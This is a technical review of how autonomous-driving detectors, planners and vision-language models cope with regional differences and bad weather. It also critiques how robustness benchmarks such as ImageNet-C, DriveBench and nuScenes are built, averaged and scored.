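Vehicles and other objects differ in appearance and size between regions. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) report that the best-selling vehicle in the United States was a pickup truck about 5 metres long, while Germany's was the 4-metre Volkswagen Golf. A detector trained on German streets may find the truck but misjudge its length.

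Road layout and upkeep also vary by region. Faded lane markings are a degraded condition in any country, but a car will encounter them far more often in some regions than in others. They leave a planner that steers between painted lines with little to follow, and an unpaved road has no lines. *Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles in Off-Road Environment Using Deep Learning* (2025) describes unpaved roads as relatively unexplored in this field and adds recordings from the Brazilian state of Bahia.

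Traffic rules and signs differ between countries. *GEODRIVE-BENCH* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) gives the example of turning right at a red light, which is usually legal in China and the United States but generally illegal in Japan, the United Kingdom and Singapore. Japan's stop sign is an upside-down triangle instead of an octagon.

Regions also differ in which side of the road traffic uses. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a planner trained in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, on a simulated map of Boston. One of its cars drifted into the oncoming lane and hit another head-on after 3.6 seconds. The side of the road also affects what a rule means. A right turn crosses the oncoming traffic in Japan but not in the United States, so a rule on turning right at a red light covers a different manoeuvre in each country.

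Finally, road users' habits differ between regions. *Robusto-1 Dataset* (2025) collects dashcam scenes from three cities in Peru that include jaywalking and reckless driving. In the mixed traffic of many Indian cities, motorcycles, auto-rickshaws, buses and pedestrians share the same strip of road. A planner designed for vehicles that keep to their lanes will often mispredict their movements, even if the system detects them all.

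### Size and appearance

Early research on moving driving systems between countries focused on detection. Wang, Chen and colleagues trained a lidar detector on KITTI, a set of recordings of clear daytime drives around Karlsruhe, and tested it on recordings by Waymo, an American robotaxi company. For fully visible cars within 30 metres, its average precision was 11.9, compared with 85.3 for the same kind of detector trained on Waymo's recordings.

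The German-trained detector could still detect American cars, but a predicted box counted as correct only if it overlapped the true one by at least 70 per cent of their combined volume. A box that is centred correctly but 12 per cent too small in every dimension overlaps by 0.88³ = 0.68, so it counts as a miss. With a looser overlap threshold, detectors trained on the other datasets did about as well on KITTI as one trained on KITTI itself.

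They then tried several corrections to the KITTI-trained detector:

| Correction | Average precision on Waymo |
|---|---|
| None | 11.9 |
| Add the average size difference to every predicted box | 16.2 |
| Retrain on KITTI cars rescaled to Waymo's average size | 53.3 |
| Retrain on ten labelled Waymo scenes | 70.9 |
| Replace each predicted size with the true one | 77.1 |
| Train on Waymo from the start | 85.3 |

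Adding the average difference probably overcorrected, because the detector already enlarged its boxes somewhat when it saw larger cars. Rescaling the training cars worked much better and required only the average height, width and length of cars in the new region, which a developer could get from sales data. The original score overstated the problem for planning. A box half a metre too short hardly matters for a distant car, though it can matter a great deal when the vehicle is squeezing past a parked one.

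In *CityGen*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of visual appearance within a single dataset, nuScenes. They trained a camera detector on its Singapore recordings and tested it on its Boston recordings, where mean average precision was only 10.18. They then generated street scenes that kept the annotated road and object layout but looked like Boston, and trained the detector on these before the real Singapore images, which raised the score to 13.06. Generated scenes in the style of Singapore raised it to 11.24, so roughly 1.8 of the 2.9 points gained came from Boston's appearance and the rest from additional training images. Because the score remained low even with the Boston-style scenes, most of the difficulty evidently came from something other than appearance.

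### A model trained on Chinese roads

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) made a wider comparison in *ScenePilot-4K*, using a dataset of 3,847 hours of online driving videos from 63 countries and regions. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter vision-language model on 200,000 samples from China, then tested it on 100,000 samples from each of four other regions. In a separate experiment, they trained a model only on data from countries that drive on the right and tested it on data from countries that drive on the left.

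All scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. "Driving decision" is the accuracy of the chosen action, such as braking or turning left. It makes up a fifth of the motion-planning score, and the rest measures errors in acceleration, heading and the planned path. The last row shows the same model after training and testing on data from around the world.

| Test | Scene description | Spatial perception | Driving decision | Motion planning |
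|---|---|---|---|---|
| China → Europe | 92.6 | 73.9 | 12.7 | 57.6 |
| China → Japan and Korea | 92.5 | 73.7 | 12.8 | 57.4 |
| China → United States | 92.7 | 74.6 | 11.7 | 59.7 |
| China → other countries | 92.0 | 75.8 | 12.7 | 63.4 |
| Right-hand → left-hand traffic | 93.7 | 75.1 | 11.0 | 58.5 |
| Worldwide → worldwide | 93.7 | 74.5 | 29.5 | 51.2 |

The China-trained model still described scenes and judged distance and direction almost as well as the worldwide model. Wang, Chu and colleagues conclude that its motion planning degraded most, especially its driving decisions. The scores support this for the decisions, which were right about 12 per cent of the time, compared with 29.5 per cent for the worldwide model. But the China-trained model's overall motion-planning score was higher, because its paths scored better. Those paths may have been easier to predict, since the two models were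 tested on different samples.

The researchers do not report how the China-trained model performs in China, so we cannot tell how much its performance dropped in other regions. Region alone may not explain the poor decisions, since ReasonDrive, a larger driving model, made the right decision only 10.5 per cent of the time even after fine-tuning on the worldwide data. The side of the road does not seem to be the main problem either, because the China-trained model did slightly worse in the United States, which drives on the right like China, than in Japan and Korea, which include left-hand traffic.

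The labels could also be a source of error. Software estimated each car's movement from ordinary video at two frames a second, and the researchers counted a car as accelerating if its speed rose by at least 0.15 metres per second each second. At that threshold, the distances a car travels in consecutive half-seconds differ by less than 4 centimetres. Averaging over the three-second path would reduce errors in the estimates, but some decisions counted as wrong may reflect incorrect labels.

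### Ignorance of local rules

GeoDrive-Bench tests whether vision-language models can apply local traffic rules without being told the country. It has 5,053 multiple-choice questions about scenes from China, India, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The model has to infer the country from clues such as signs and number plates, then choose an answer that may be correct there but wrong in another country.

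Average scores hid large differences between countries. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 97.0 per cent of the American perception questions correctly but only 16.4 per cent of the Japanese ones. When Ma and colleagues added the relevant rule to the prompt, its score on the Japanese questions rose to 82.4 per cent. The model could evidently extract enough detail from many of the images but lacked the information needed to interpret the signs. Asking models to reason step by step before answering often made them less accurate; Qwen3-VL-8B's overall accuracy fell from 58.8 to 50.5 per cent.

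The researchers also examined about 500 errors by another model, InternVL3-8B, and a version of it that they had trained on local rules. They sorted the errors into four types: misperceiving the scene, mistaking the country, lacking knowledge of the local rule, and faulty reasoning. Before the training, lack of knowledge of the rule accounted for 84 per cent of the errors in Japan and 77 per cent in India. These figures are approximate, because 500 errors spread over two models and six countries leave only about 40 for each percentage.

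Their training method, DriveOPD, uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees the image, the question and the local rule, with the country's name removed. The student sees only the image and the question. Training reduces

KL( P(answer | image, question, rule) ‖ P(answer | image, question) )

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they match. The student thus learns to answer as if it had the rule in front of it. InternVL3's overall accuracy rose from 61.0 to 77.3 per cent, about the same as when the untrained model received the rule in its prompt.

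This does not show that the model could handle a seventh country, because the training covered the same six. After training, InternVL3's accuracy fell from 75.3 to 66.8 per cent on perception questions from China and from 70.4 to 60.9 per cent on prediction questions from Singapore. A manufacturer that looked only at the overall gain of 16 points would miss both declines. Answering multiple-choice questions is also different from driving. Before this training, InternVL3 got 48.5 per cent right without seeing any images, partly because cautious answers such as slowing down are often correct.

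### Fixing one cause at a time

After the training, ignorance of the rule caused 34 per cent of the remaining errors in Japan, down from 84, and 26 per cent in China, down from 69. Misperception and faulty reasoning made up a larger share than before, but that share can grow even if the model's perception is no worse. Suppose the model originally made 100 errors in Japan, 84 from ignorance of the rules and 16 from other causes. If the training left those 16 unchanged and rule errors now make up 34 per cent of the total, there are about 24 errors, 8 of them from ignorance of the rules. The same 16 errors have gone from 16 to 66 per cent of the total.

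Errors can also conceal one another. A model that misreads a sign and doesn't know the rule will still give the wrong answer after learning the rule. If a correct answer requires both correct perception and the right rule, and the two are independent, then

accuracy = P(perceives correctly) × P(applies the right rule)

A hypothetical model perceives correctly 90 per cent of the time. It scores 90 per cent at home, where it always applies the right rule, but 45 per cent abroad, where it does so half the time. Improving its perception to 99 per cent would add 9 points at home but only 4.5 abroad. Teaching it to apply the foreign rules correctly 95 per cent of the time, without improving perception, would raise its foreign score to 85.5 per cent and leave perception as the larger source of error.

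A safety gain measured in clean conditions can shrink when a system moves to another region if the developer improved the part that limited it at home but a different part limits it in the new region. The order of repairs also matters. A developer who tests better perception before teaching the system the local traffic rules might wrongly conclude that better perception adds little.

### Learning a new city from its map

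A planner must handle the shape of a new region's roads as well as its rules and signs. Developers usually adapt planners by recording human drivers in the new city, which is slow and expensive. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues propose NOMAD, a method that uses a map of the lanes and rough figures for speed limits and traffic density instead of these recordings.

The researchers trained a planner to imitate human drivers in Boston. They then filled a simulated map of Singapore with cars, gave each a destination, and let copies of the planner control all of them. A car gained 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 0.75 each for a collision and for leaving the road. A further penalty discouraged the planner from straying too far from the human-like driving it had learned in Boston. A planner trained from scratch without that penalty reached its destination about 99 per cent of the time,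 but its driving looked less human.

In tests on 800 recorded traffic situations from Singapore, each lasting nine seconds, the results were:

| Outcome | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 42.3% | 92.3% |
| Failed after leaving the road | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Failed after a collision | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Failed only by running out of time | 20.5% | 6.5% |

Versions of the planner saved at different points in training reached the destination between 87 and 94 per cent of the time. Some failures involved both a collision and leaving the road, so they appear in two rows. The collision figures cover only failed trips. A collision did not end a trip, so a car that hit something and still reached its destination counted as a success.

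The original planner succeeded only 55.8 per cent of the time in Boston, and moving it to Singapore lowered that rate by about 13.5 points. The rest of the 50-point improvement must come from correcting weaknesses the planner already had in Boston. Practice on Boston's roads alone helped less in Singapore than practice on Singapore's map, so the local map also made a difference.

In another experiment, the researchers isolated the effect of driving side by mirroring the map of Singapore so that traffic kept to the right, as in Boston. The unadapted planner's success rate rose from 42.3 to 44.0 per cent, recovering less than 2 of the 13.5 points lost. Road shape, junction layout and traffic density probably account for much of the rest. NOMAD also improved a planner that moved from Boston to Pittsburgh, where traffic also keeps to the right.

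The simulator supplied the positions of nearby cars and road edges, so the experiment did not test perception. The rewards did not cover signs or local courtesy. All the Singapore situations came from one district, and the researchers used the same road network for training and testing. When the surrounding cars followed recorded human paths without reacting, success rates fell, although the adapted planner still succeeded much more often than the original. RoCA, another adaptation method, does use recordings from the new city but concentrates on the most informative ones.

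### Regions with little data

Most of this evidence comes from places that already have large driving datasets. ScenePilot-4K is unusually broad, but it mainly covers developed countries and others with fairly good infrastructure. Its "other countries" score is therefore weak evidence of how a system would perform on unpaved roads in rural Africa.

India has more data than most developing countries. *Solving Scene Understanding for Autonomous Navigation in Unstructured Environments* (2025) reports that segmentation methods that work well on Cityscapes tend to do poorly on recordings from Hyderabad and Bengaluru. *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025) compares detectors on images from Bengaluru's traffic cameras. One trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, had a mean average precision of 0.40 for cars, buses and trucks. The same type of detector scored 0.67 after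 training on local images. But the improvement cannot be credited to Indian traffic alone, because the cameras are fixed above the street and the local training also taught the detector that unfamiliar viewpoint.

Other Indian datasets cover regional variation that Cityscapes lacks. *RoadscapesQA* (Iyer, Rathinagiriswaran and Jyothikamalesh, 2026) has up to 9,000 images of highways, village paths and congested streets by day and night. *iWatchRoad* (2025) has more than 7,000 annotated dashcam frames for detecting potholes, some from unpaved rural roads.

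In *Simulating Refractive Distortions and Weather-Induced Artifacts for Resource-Constrained Autonomous Perception*, Mots'oehli, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the lack of driving data from Africa as a key obstacle. As a stopgap, they add artificial fog, lens flare and the distortions of cheap lenses to dashcam footage. This can help prepare a system for poor images, but not for how minibus drivers behave at a junction.

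### Separating region from weather, cameras and labels

Regions also differ in weather, and researchers often record them with different cameras and label them by different conventions. Suppose a system scores 80 in dry weather and 50 in rain, both in its home country and in a new one. If 90 per cent of the home recordings are dry but only half of the foreign ones are, its average score is 77 at home and 65 abroad. The 12-point drop looks like a regional effect, but it comes entirely from the larger share of rainy recordings. Comparing the two countries separately for dry and rainy recordings would show this.

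The detection experiments from 2020 show that a single pair of datasets can give a misleading picture of how much accuracy a detector loses between Germany and the United States. The KITTI-trained detector scored 73 points lower on Waymo's American recordings than a detector trained on them. On recordings from Palo Alto by the ride-hailing company Lyft, the gap was only about 35 points. Lyft's recordings, like KITTI's, were all made by day and in clear weather, while Waymo's include rain and darkness and were made with a different arrangement of lidars. A detector trained on Argoverse, a dataset from Miami and Pittsburgh, lost 45 points on Waymo even though both datasets were recorded in the United States.

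GeoDrive-Bench has a similar problem, because each country's scenes come from a different dataset. The questions also differ by country, with many of the Japanese ones about road signs and the Indian ones focused on pedestrians and overtaking. A low score in Japan may show that a model doesn't know Japanese signs, without showing that it would drive worse there overall.

Studies can treat a dataset as if it were a single geography. *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (2026) compares models that predict how traffic will move. Training on a mixture of nuPlan and Argoverse 2 reduced prediction error on unseen Argoverse 2 recordings by 16.5 per cent compared with training on the same amount of nuPlan data. But nuPlan, the single geography in this comparison, covers four cities in two countries. The mixture also included recordings from the dataset used for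 the test, so the model may have benefited as much from familiarity with that dataset as from geographic variety. Training on three times as much Argoverse 2 data alone did not match the mixture, but that result comes from a single, unstable training run.

It is better to change one thing at a time, as *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* does in a simulator built from real recordings. Going from rural to urban roads reduced driving success by about 31 per cent, as did going from day to night. Replacing the other road users, for instance cars with animals, reduced it by about 10 per cent, and moderate rain by about 7. The effects of combined changes did not simply add up. Some partly cancelled out, while changing the season and the time of day together was especially harmful. A comparison between countries in dry daylight therefore may not hold on a wet night.

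Matching needs recordings of each condition in each place, and these are often missing. In Bahia, for example, the researchers could not record every kind of poor visibility at every location. A matched comparison is also not enough to decide whether a car can operate in Mumbai. For that, the manufacturer needs the car's score with the monsoon included and, because human crash rates also differ between regions, a local standard to compare it with. Matching is useful for finding out what to repair, because it shows how much of the loss remains when the weather, the cameras and the labels are the same.

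## What the construction of a benchmark reveals and hides

Few published benchmarks match their recordings this carefully. A benchmark's builders decide which recordings to include, whether to degrade them artificially, how to average the results and what developers may train on. Each decision limits what a reader can conclude from the score.

### How much bad weather a test contains

*nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes its dataset more fully than most papers do. The dataset has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each. Of its 40,000 annotated frames, 55 per cent come from Boston and 45 per cent from Singapore, 19.4 per cent show rain, and 11.6 per cent were recorded at night. A scene counts as rainy if there are drops on the windscreen, even when no rain is falling, so a good score on rainy scenes is weak evidence of good performance in a downpour.

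For other datasets, the comparison shows only whether night and rain are included. KITTI and Cityscapes have neither. Waymo Open, recorded at three locations in the United States, has both, but its "yes" for night would be the same whether night made up 1 per cent of the recordings or 50.

NAVSIM takes its scenes from nuPlan, where the hours of driving recorded are a poor measure of how varied the driving is. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) compares about 120 hours of nuPlan driving from Boston with about 120 from Singapore. On average, each combination of road layout and surrounding traffic occurred more than 2,000 times in the Singapore data and fewer than 1,000 times in the Boston data, but the Boston data had more examples of a car following another vehicle or approaching a crossing.

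A small share of night driving has little effect on an average. Suppose a system scores 60 by day and 30 at night, on a test with the same share of night as nuScenes:

0.884 × 60 + 0.116 × 30 = 56.5

In a hypothetical example, an update raises a system's day score to 62 but lowers its night score from 30 to 20, and the average still rises to 57.1. This calculation is exact for accuracy but approximate for average precision, which is computed from all detections pooled together. The example's gap between day and night is realistic. In the nuScenes study, a lidar detector scored 36 per cent lower at night than on the whole test, and camera detectors scored 55 to 58 per cent lower.

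The mix of conditions in a dataset also differs from what a car meets on the road. The nuScenes team picked scenes by hand from 15 hours of driving, favouring busy junctions, roadworks, jaywalkers and other difficult situations. If the benchmark reports day and night scores separately, a reader can weight them to match a particular fleet's driving. For a taxi fleet that does 40 per cent of its driving at night, the update in the example lowers the average from 48.0 to 45.2.

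A separate score for each condition requires enough recordings of that condition. In a test set of 150 scenes with the same composition, about 17 scenes would be at night, totaling less than six minutes of driving. If rain and darkness occurred independently, only three or four scenes would have both.

Researchers sometimes exclude a benchmark's difficult scenes. *R-AGNO-RPN* (2020) compares a detector on KITTI and nuScenes, and leaves out the nuScenes night scenes because KITTI was recorded entirely in daylight. This exclusion is sensible in a study of how detectors cope with different lidars, but a reader who saw only "tested on nuScenes" might assume that the detector had been tested at night.

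### How researchers make artificial bad weather

Adding more real fog to a test is difficult. Panwar and colleagues point out that researchers can't choose its density, that the light and traffic usually change with it, and that there is rarely a clear recording of the same scene. Adding the fog with software avoids all three problems.

Most artificial corruptions used today derive from ImageNet-C, a benchmark built from ordinary photographs and introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It has 15 kinds of corruption, each at five severities. Four involve weather and light (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and the rest are noise, blur and digital faults such as heavy compression.

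The methods for simulating degraded conditions are fairly simple. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, by Xie, Kong and colleagues, describes typical ones used in DriveBench, a set of driving questions with corrupted images. To imitate darkness, software lowers the brightness and adds two types of noise. For snow, it scatters random specks, smears them to suggest falling and blends them into the picture. For water on the lens, it adds transparent circles and then applies a blur, and for a failed camera it uses a black image.

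Fog in ImageNet-C and DriveBench is a random cloud pattern laid over the photograph. The pattern does not thicken with distance as real fog does, so it may hide a car five metres away as much as one a hundred metres away. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) lists a newer set, ImageNet-3DCC, which uses the three-dimensional shape of the scene to make fog and blur more realistic.

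### Whether artificial tests predict real ones

The best-known negative result comes from *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), which tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. It calculated each classifier's effective robustness, meaning how far its score under changed conditions exceeds what its clean score predicts. Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to artificial corruptions correlated at only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the standard test. Many techniques that helped against noise and blur gave no advantage on the new photographs. Training on much larger and more varied datasets was the main exception, though it did not always help.

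However, ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs, not images of bad weather. The result is good evidence that robustness to corruptions doesn't carry over to every kind of shift, but we can't infer from it whether performance in artificial fog predicts performance in real fog.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested that more directly. They took segmentation models trained on Cityscapes, and scored them both on artificially corrupted Cityscapes images and on ACDC's real photographs. These are the correlations between the two sets of scores:

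| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the overall figure that researchers no longer need to photograph bad weather to test robustness. That goes too far, because they correlated raw scores without allowing for the clean score. A generally better model tends to do better on both tests, and this alone can produce a high correlation. Suppose every model's score on each test is its clean score plus a deviation, and the deviations on the two tests have nothing to do with each other. The correlation is then

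r = σ²(clean) / (σ²(clean) + σ²(deviation))

If clean scores have a standard deviation of 6 points and the deviations have one of 3, r is 36/45 = 0.80. The artificial test would then add no information about real weather to the clean score.

The low correlation for fog is more informative, since differences in general quality should have raised it too. It is probably low because the artificial fog leaves out the effect of distance. The brightness corruption is a poor substitute for night because it makes a daytime picture lighter. Oddly, artificial frost, a semi-transparent picture of ice, predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, so a corruption's name is evidently a poor guide to what it measures. All these results are for the middle of five severity levels and may differ in thicker fog.

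*Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It trains detectors with artificial bad weather and tests them, without further training, on real recordings from the K-Radar dataset. Averaged over rain, sleet, fog, overcast skies and two levels of snow, the average precision of its new method, DCDA, was 2.7 or 3.6 points higher than that of an earlier method, L4DR, depending on the training set-up. An advantage gained with artificial weather can therefore hold in real weather, at least for this pair of methods. But the average doesn't show how the detectors performed in fog alone, which an evaluator choosing one for fog would want to know.

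### Two ways to average the same errors

With 15 corruptions at five severities, a model gets 75 error rates. Hendrycks and Dietterich combine them by comparing the model with a baseline, an early network called AlexNet. For each kind of corruption c, they add up the model's errors E over the severities s and divide by the baseline's:

CE = Σ E(model, s, c) / Σ E(baseline, s, c)

The mean over all corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. The relative version first subtracts the clean error from each term:

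relative CE = Σ [E(model, s, c) − E(model, clean)] / Σ [E(baseline, s, c) − E(baseline, clean)]

Plain mCE measures how often a model is wrong under corruption, while relative mCE measures how much its error rises from clean images to corrupted ones, so it is a version of the robustness gap. Of the three hypothetical systems from earlier, the baseline is wrong on 20 per cent of clean images and 60 per cent of corrupted ones.

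| System | Clean error | Corrupted error | CE | Relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| B | 5% | 38% | 63.3% | 82.5% |
| C | 5% | 43% | 71.7% | 95.0% |

Lower is better in the last two columns. B scores best on the plain measure and A on the relative one, although B makes fewer errors in both conditions. A similar thing happened with real networks. From AlexNet to the much newer ResNet-50, clean error fell from 43.5 to 23.9 per cent and mCE from 100 to 76.7. The relative measure suggested a slight decline in robustness, even though ResNet-50 was the better network to use on a corrupted image.

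Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline can be used, even one that is always wrong. But the baseline determines how much each corruption counts, so changing it can change which model ranks higher. Suppose one model has error rates of 40 per cent in fog and 30 per cent under changed brightness, and another has rates of 50 and 24 per cent. With a baseline that is always wrong, their mCEs are 35 and 37, so the first model ranks higher. With a baseline that has error rates of 80 and 40 per cent, their mCEs are 62.5 and 61.3, so the second ranks higher. Brightness errors now count for more than fog errors because the baseline makes fewer of them.

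Averaging over severities can also conceal a sudden failure. A model with an error rate of 10 per cent at four severities and 90 per cent at the fifth has the same average as a model with 26 per cent at all five. The first may be safe to use in moderate fog if the car reliably stops in dense fog, whereas the second has a 26 per cent error rate even in light haze.

Models that write their paths as text sometimes produce nothing usable. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) criticises earlier tests for leaving such cases out of both displacement error and collision rate. If fog stops a model from producing a usable path in the 20 hardest of 100 scenes, and the average omits those scenes, its score may improve. The benchmark introduces its own corruption scores to account for these failures.

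An average over different tasks can even give first place to a model with very poor perception. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The RoboSense Challenge*, report on a 2025 competition in which one track asked models questions about driving scenes with degraded images. The final score gave a weight of 0.2 to the first phase and 0.8 to the second:

| Entry | Multiple-choice perception, phase 1 → 2 | Average of all tasks, phase 1 → 2 |
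|---|---|---|
| TQL (first place) | 92.5 → 53.1 | 63.4 → 60.4 |
| UCAS-CSU (second place) | 77.4 → 84.7 | 66.1 → 56.8 |
| Organisers' baseline | 75.5 → 78.6 | 42.5 → 43.7 |

In the second phase, the winner had the lowest perception score of the eleven teams listed, 25 points below the organisers' baseline. It won because it did well on other tasks, including a new one that asked which corruption was present, where it scored 100 per cent. Recognising that an image is blurred is useful, but it is a different skill from recognising what the image shows. The percentages in the table are consistent with only 53 perception questions in the first phase and 98 in the second, which is too few to rank teams with similar scores. A fall from about 49 correct answers out of 53 to 52 out of 98 is still unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't measure the effect of corruption because the two phases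 used different questions.

### When the test resembles the training

A developer can do well on a corruption test by training on the same corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage this and ask researchers to disclose it, because a network trained on one type of blur often fails on another. A good score may then show only that the network has learned the simulated blur. In the RoboSense competition, training on corrupted images was common among the leading entries. This is a legitimate way to build a more robust model, but it doesn't show how the model would handle a fault that nobody simulated.

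Test scenes can leak into the training data. nuScenes has 40 annotated frames per scene, half a second apart. If a researcher assigned 80 per cent of all frames to training at random, about 96 per cent of the test frames would have at least one adjacent frame in the training set. Dividing the data by scene avoids this, but all the scenes come from five neighbourhoods and 84 recorded drives. A model may therefore be tested on streets it was trained on, even when the scenes are new, so a good score is weaker evidence about unfamiliar streets than it appears.

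DriveBench took its 200 camera moments from the training portion of DriveLM, an earlier collection of questions about nuScenes scenes, so models trained on DriveLM may have seen some of the questions before. DriveBench also favored cases that GPT-4o could interpret correctly, to make sure that a single image held enough information, and then tested GPT-4o along with other models. Both choices make comparisons between models less fair, though they matter less for comparing one model's answers with and without images.

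### Good scores without images

That comparison produced DriveBench's most important result. Xie and colleagues first examined the original DriveLM questions, using DriveLM-Agent, a model trained on them. For multiple-choice questions about how a given object was moving, "going ahead" was by far the most common right answer. The model's accuracy was as follows:

| Input | How an object moves | What the car itself will do |
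|---|---|---|
| Normal images | 95.6% | 58.8% |
| Blank images | 64.9% | 28.2% |
| No visual features at all | 90.7% | 35.9% |
| Random guessing | 27.6% | 23.4% |

In the last test, the researchers set to zero the features that the model computes from the images. It still answered more than 90 per cent of the questions about objects correctly, evidently because it had memorised the usual answer. The questions about the car's own behaviour were harder to guess because, although going straight was right in 78.6 per cent of them, the answer also had to include the speed.

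A test like this can make a model that ignores the images look robust. Fog would not lower the 90.7 per cent scored without images, while a model that used the images properly might fall from 95.6 to 85 per cent and appear much less robust. Subtracting the score without images gives a better idea of what the test measures. Here the difference is 4.9 points, so a model that reverted to the usual answer whenever the image was unclear would lose at most about five points, however thick the fog.

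DriveBench has a more even mix of answers, and the result above 90 per cent does not apply to it. Going straight is still the right steering answer in more than half of its behaviour questions, to keep some resemblance to real traffic. DriveBench tested 12 vision-language models, and many gave plausible answers to text-only questions that scored about as well as answers based on clear images. This was partly because another language model graded the open answers, and without detailed criteria it gave good marks to general advice such as keeping a safe distance. The models also rarely mentioned that an image was corrupted unless asked.

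Planners have a similar shortcut. A car driving straight at 50 kilometres an hour will usually be doing much the same three seconds later, so a planner can predict its path fairly well from its speed and recent steering alone. Suppose 80 per cent of the drives in an open-loop test go straight. A planner that uses only the car's own motion has an average error of 0.5 metres on those drives and 3 metres on the rest, or 1.0 overall. A planner that uses cameras has errors of 0.6 and 2.4 metres, or 0.96 overall. The scores are nearly equal, but only the second planner can respond to a stopped lorry. In fog, its overall error might rise to 1.2 metres, while the planner without cameras would stay at 1.0 and look safer and more robust.

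In the fog experiment, Alpamayo R1's mean error hardly rose in dense fog, but this may be partly because the model also received the car's recent motion. Although it did far better than the rule of continuing at the same speed, a trained network could extract much more from that motion than the rule does. Running the same drives with blank images would show how much the model's accuracy in fog depended on what it could see.

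### Better designs and what they cost

Matched pairs, such as Fail2Drive's altered routes and the simulated fog of Panwar and colleagues, are the most direct way to isolate the effect of a degraded condition. But real conditions seldom change one at a time. On a foggy morning, other drivers slow down and switch on their lights, and a pair that differs only in its pixels leaves this out. A matched test also can't be more realistic than the fog or the simulator it uses.

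An evaluator can leave some corruptions out of the training data to test whether a system has learned to handle more than the ones it has seen. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* has separate tests for unfamiliar kinds of weather, unfamiliar severities and both together. It also trains detectors on real recordings of normal weather and light snow, then tests them in heavy snow. In heavy snow, its method, DCDA, beat L4DR by 9.0 points of average precision for 3D boxes, a much larger margin than when detectors trained on artificial weather were tested on real weather.

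A benchmark should vary the severity of a condition as well as its type. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, Panwar and colleagues found that training detectors on several fog densities worked better than training on one. The mixed-density detectors did about as well as single-density detectors trained on a third more images. A test at one density could therefore overrate a model that happened to be trained at that density.

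Held-out tests lose their value once developers can practise on them. ImageNet-C-bar, a set of corruptions chosen to look different from those in ImageNet-C, helped for a while but is also public. A regulator could keep its test secret, as the RoboSense organisers did in their second phase, but that would make it harder for outside researchers to check the test for mistakes.

Closed-loop scoring is the best protection against planners that rely on the car's own speed as a shortcut, because a planner that continues as before will soon run into something. However, it takes more computing time and uses less realistic images. It also makes clean and degraded runs harder to keep matched, since two runs that begin identically diverge as soon as the car acts differently in one of them.

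A test report should include results for the worst conditions as well as the average. Agnihotri and colleagues use the lowest score across all corruptions, which correlated slightly better with results in real bad weather than the average did. For planners, an evaluator can report the mean error in the worst 5 per cent of cases. Two planners may both have a mean error of 2 metres while their worst cases average 6 and 20 metres. However, such figures rest on little data. In a test with three rainy night scenes, one unusual scene can decide the result, and the lowest of many noisy scores will be too low on average. Choosing the groups of conditions in advance and collecting more recordings for them helps, but this is expensive because those conditions are rare.

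### The same event on video, in a simulator and on a track

A remaining problem is that results from generated videos, simulators and real cars usually concern different events. One test may show a van cutting in from the left at low speed, and another a car cutting in from the right on a motorway. *SSP* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds matched versions of two dangerous events: a vehicle cutting in, and a pedestrian or cyclist crossing the car's path.

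The team started with an artificially generated accident video for each event. A vision-language model listed the features that defined the event, and people checked the list. The team then rebuilt the event in the CARLA simulator and staged it on a closed test track with remotely controlled targets. The road layout, the roles of those involved, their main movements, the type of conflict and the order of passing had to stay the same. The background, textures and exact speeds could differ.

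As the three versions ran at different speeds, Feng and colleagues compared moments by their position within the event:

φ = (t − t_start) / (t_end − t_start)

If a pedestrian steps out four seconds into a ten-second video and two seconds into a five-second one, φ is 0.4 in both, so the moments correspond.

Three driving models then described each video and planned a path at nine moments. The combined score runs from 0 to 1, with 30 per cent for understanding the scene, 30 per cent for the quality of the path over the next second, 20 per cent for recognising the critical road user exactly, and 20 per cent for producing valid output and slowing down in response to the danger. Missing answers count as wrong, which avoids the problem that *RoboDriveVLM* describes.

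The models scored highest on average in the track videos, with 0.33, followed by the simulator with 0.29 and the generated videos with 0.26. But the order depended on the event. For cutting in, the simulator came first. Feng and colleagues also report that Alpamayo-R1 was the best model in both events, averaged over the three settings. Applying their weights to the published results for each video gives a more complicated picture:

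| Event | Setting | Alpamayo-R1 | OpenEMMA | LLaViDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting in | Generated video | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Cutting in | Simulator | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Cutting in | Test track | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Crossing | Generated video | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Crossing | Simulator | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Crossing | Test track | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.27 |

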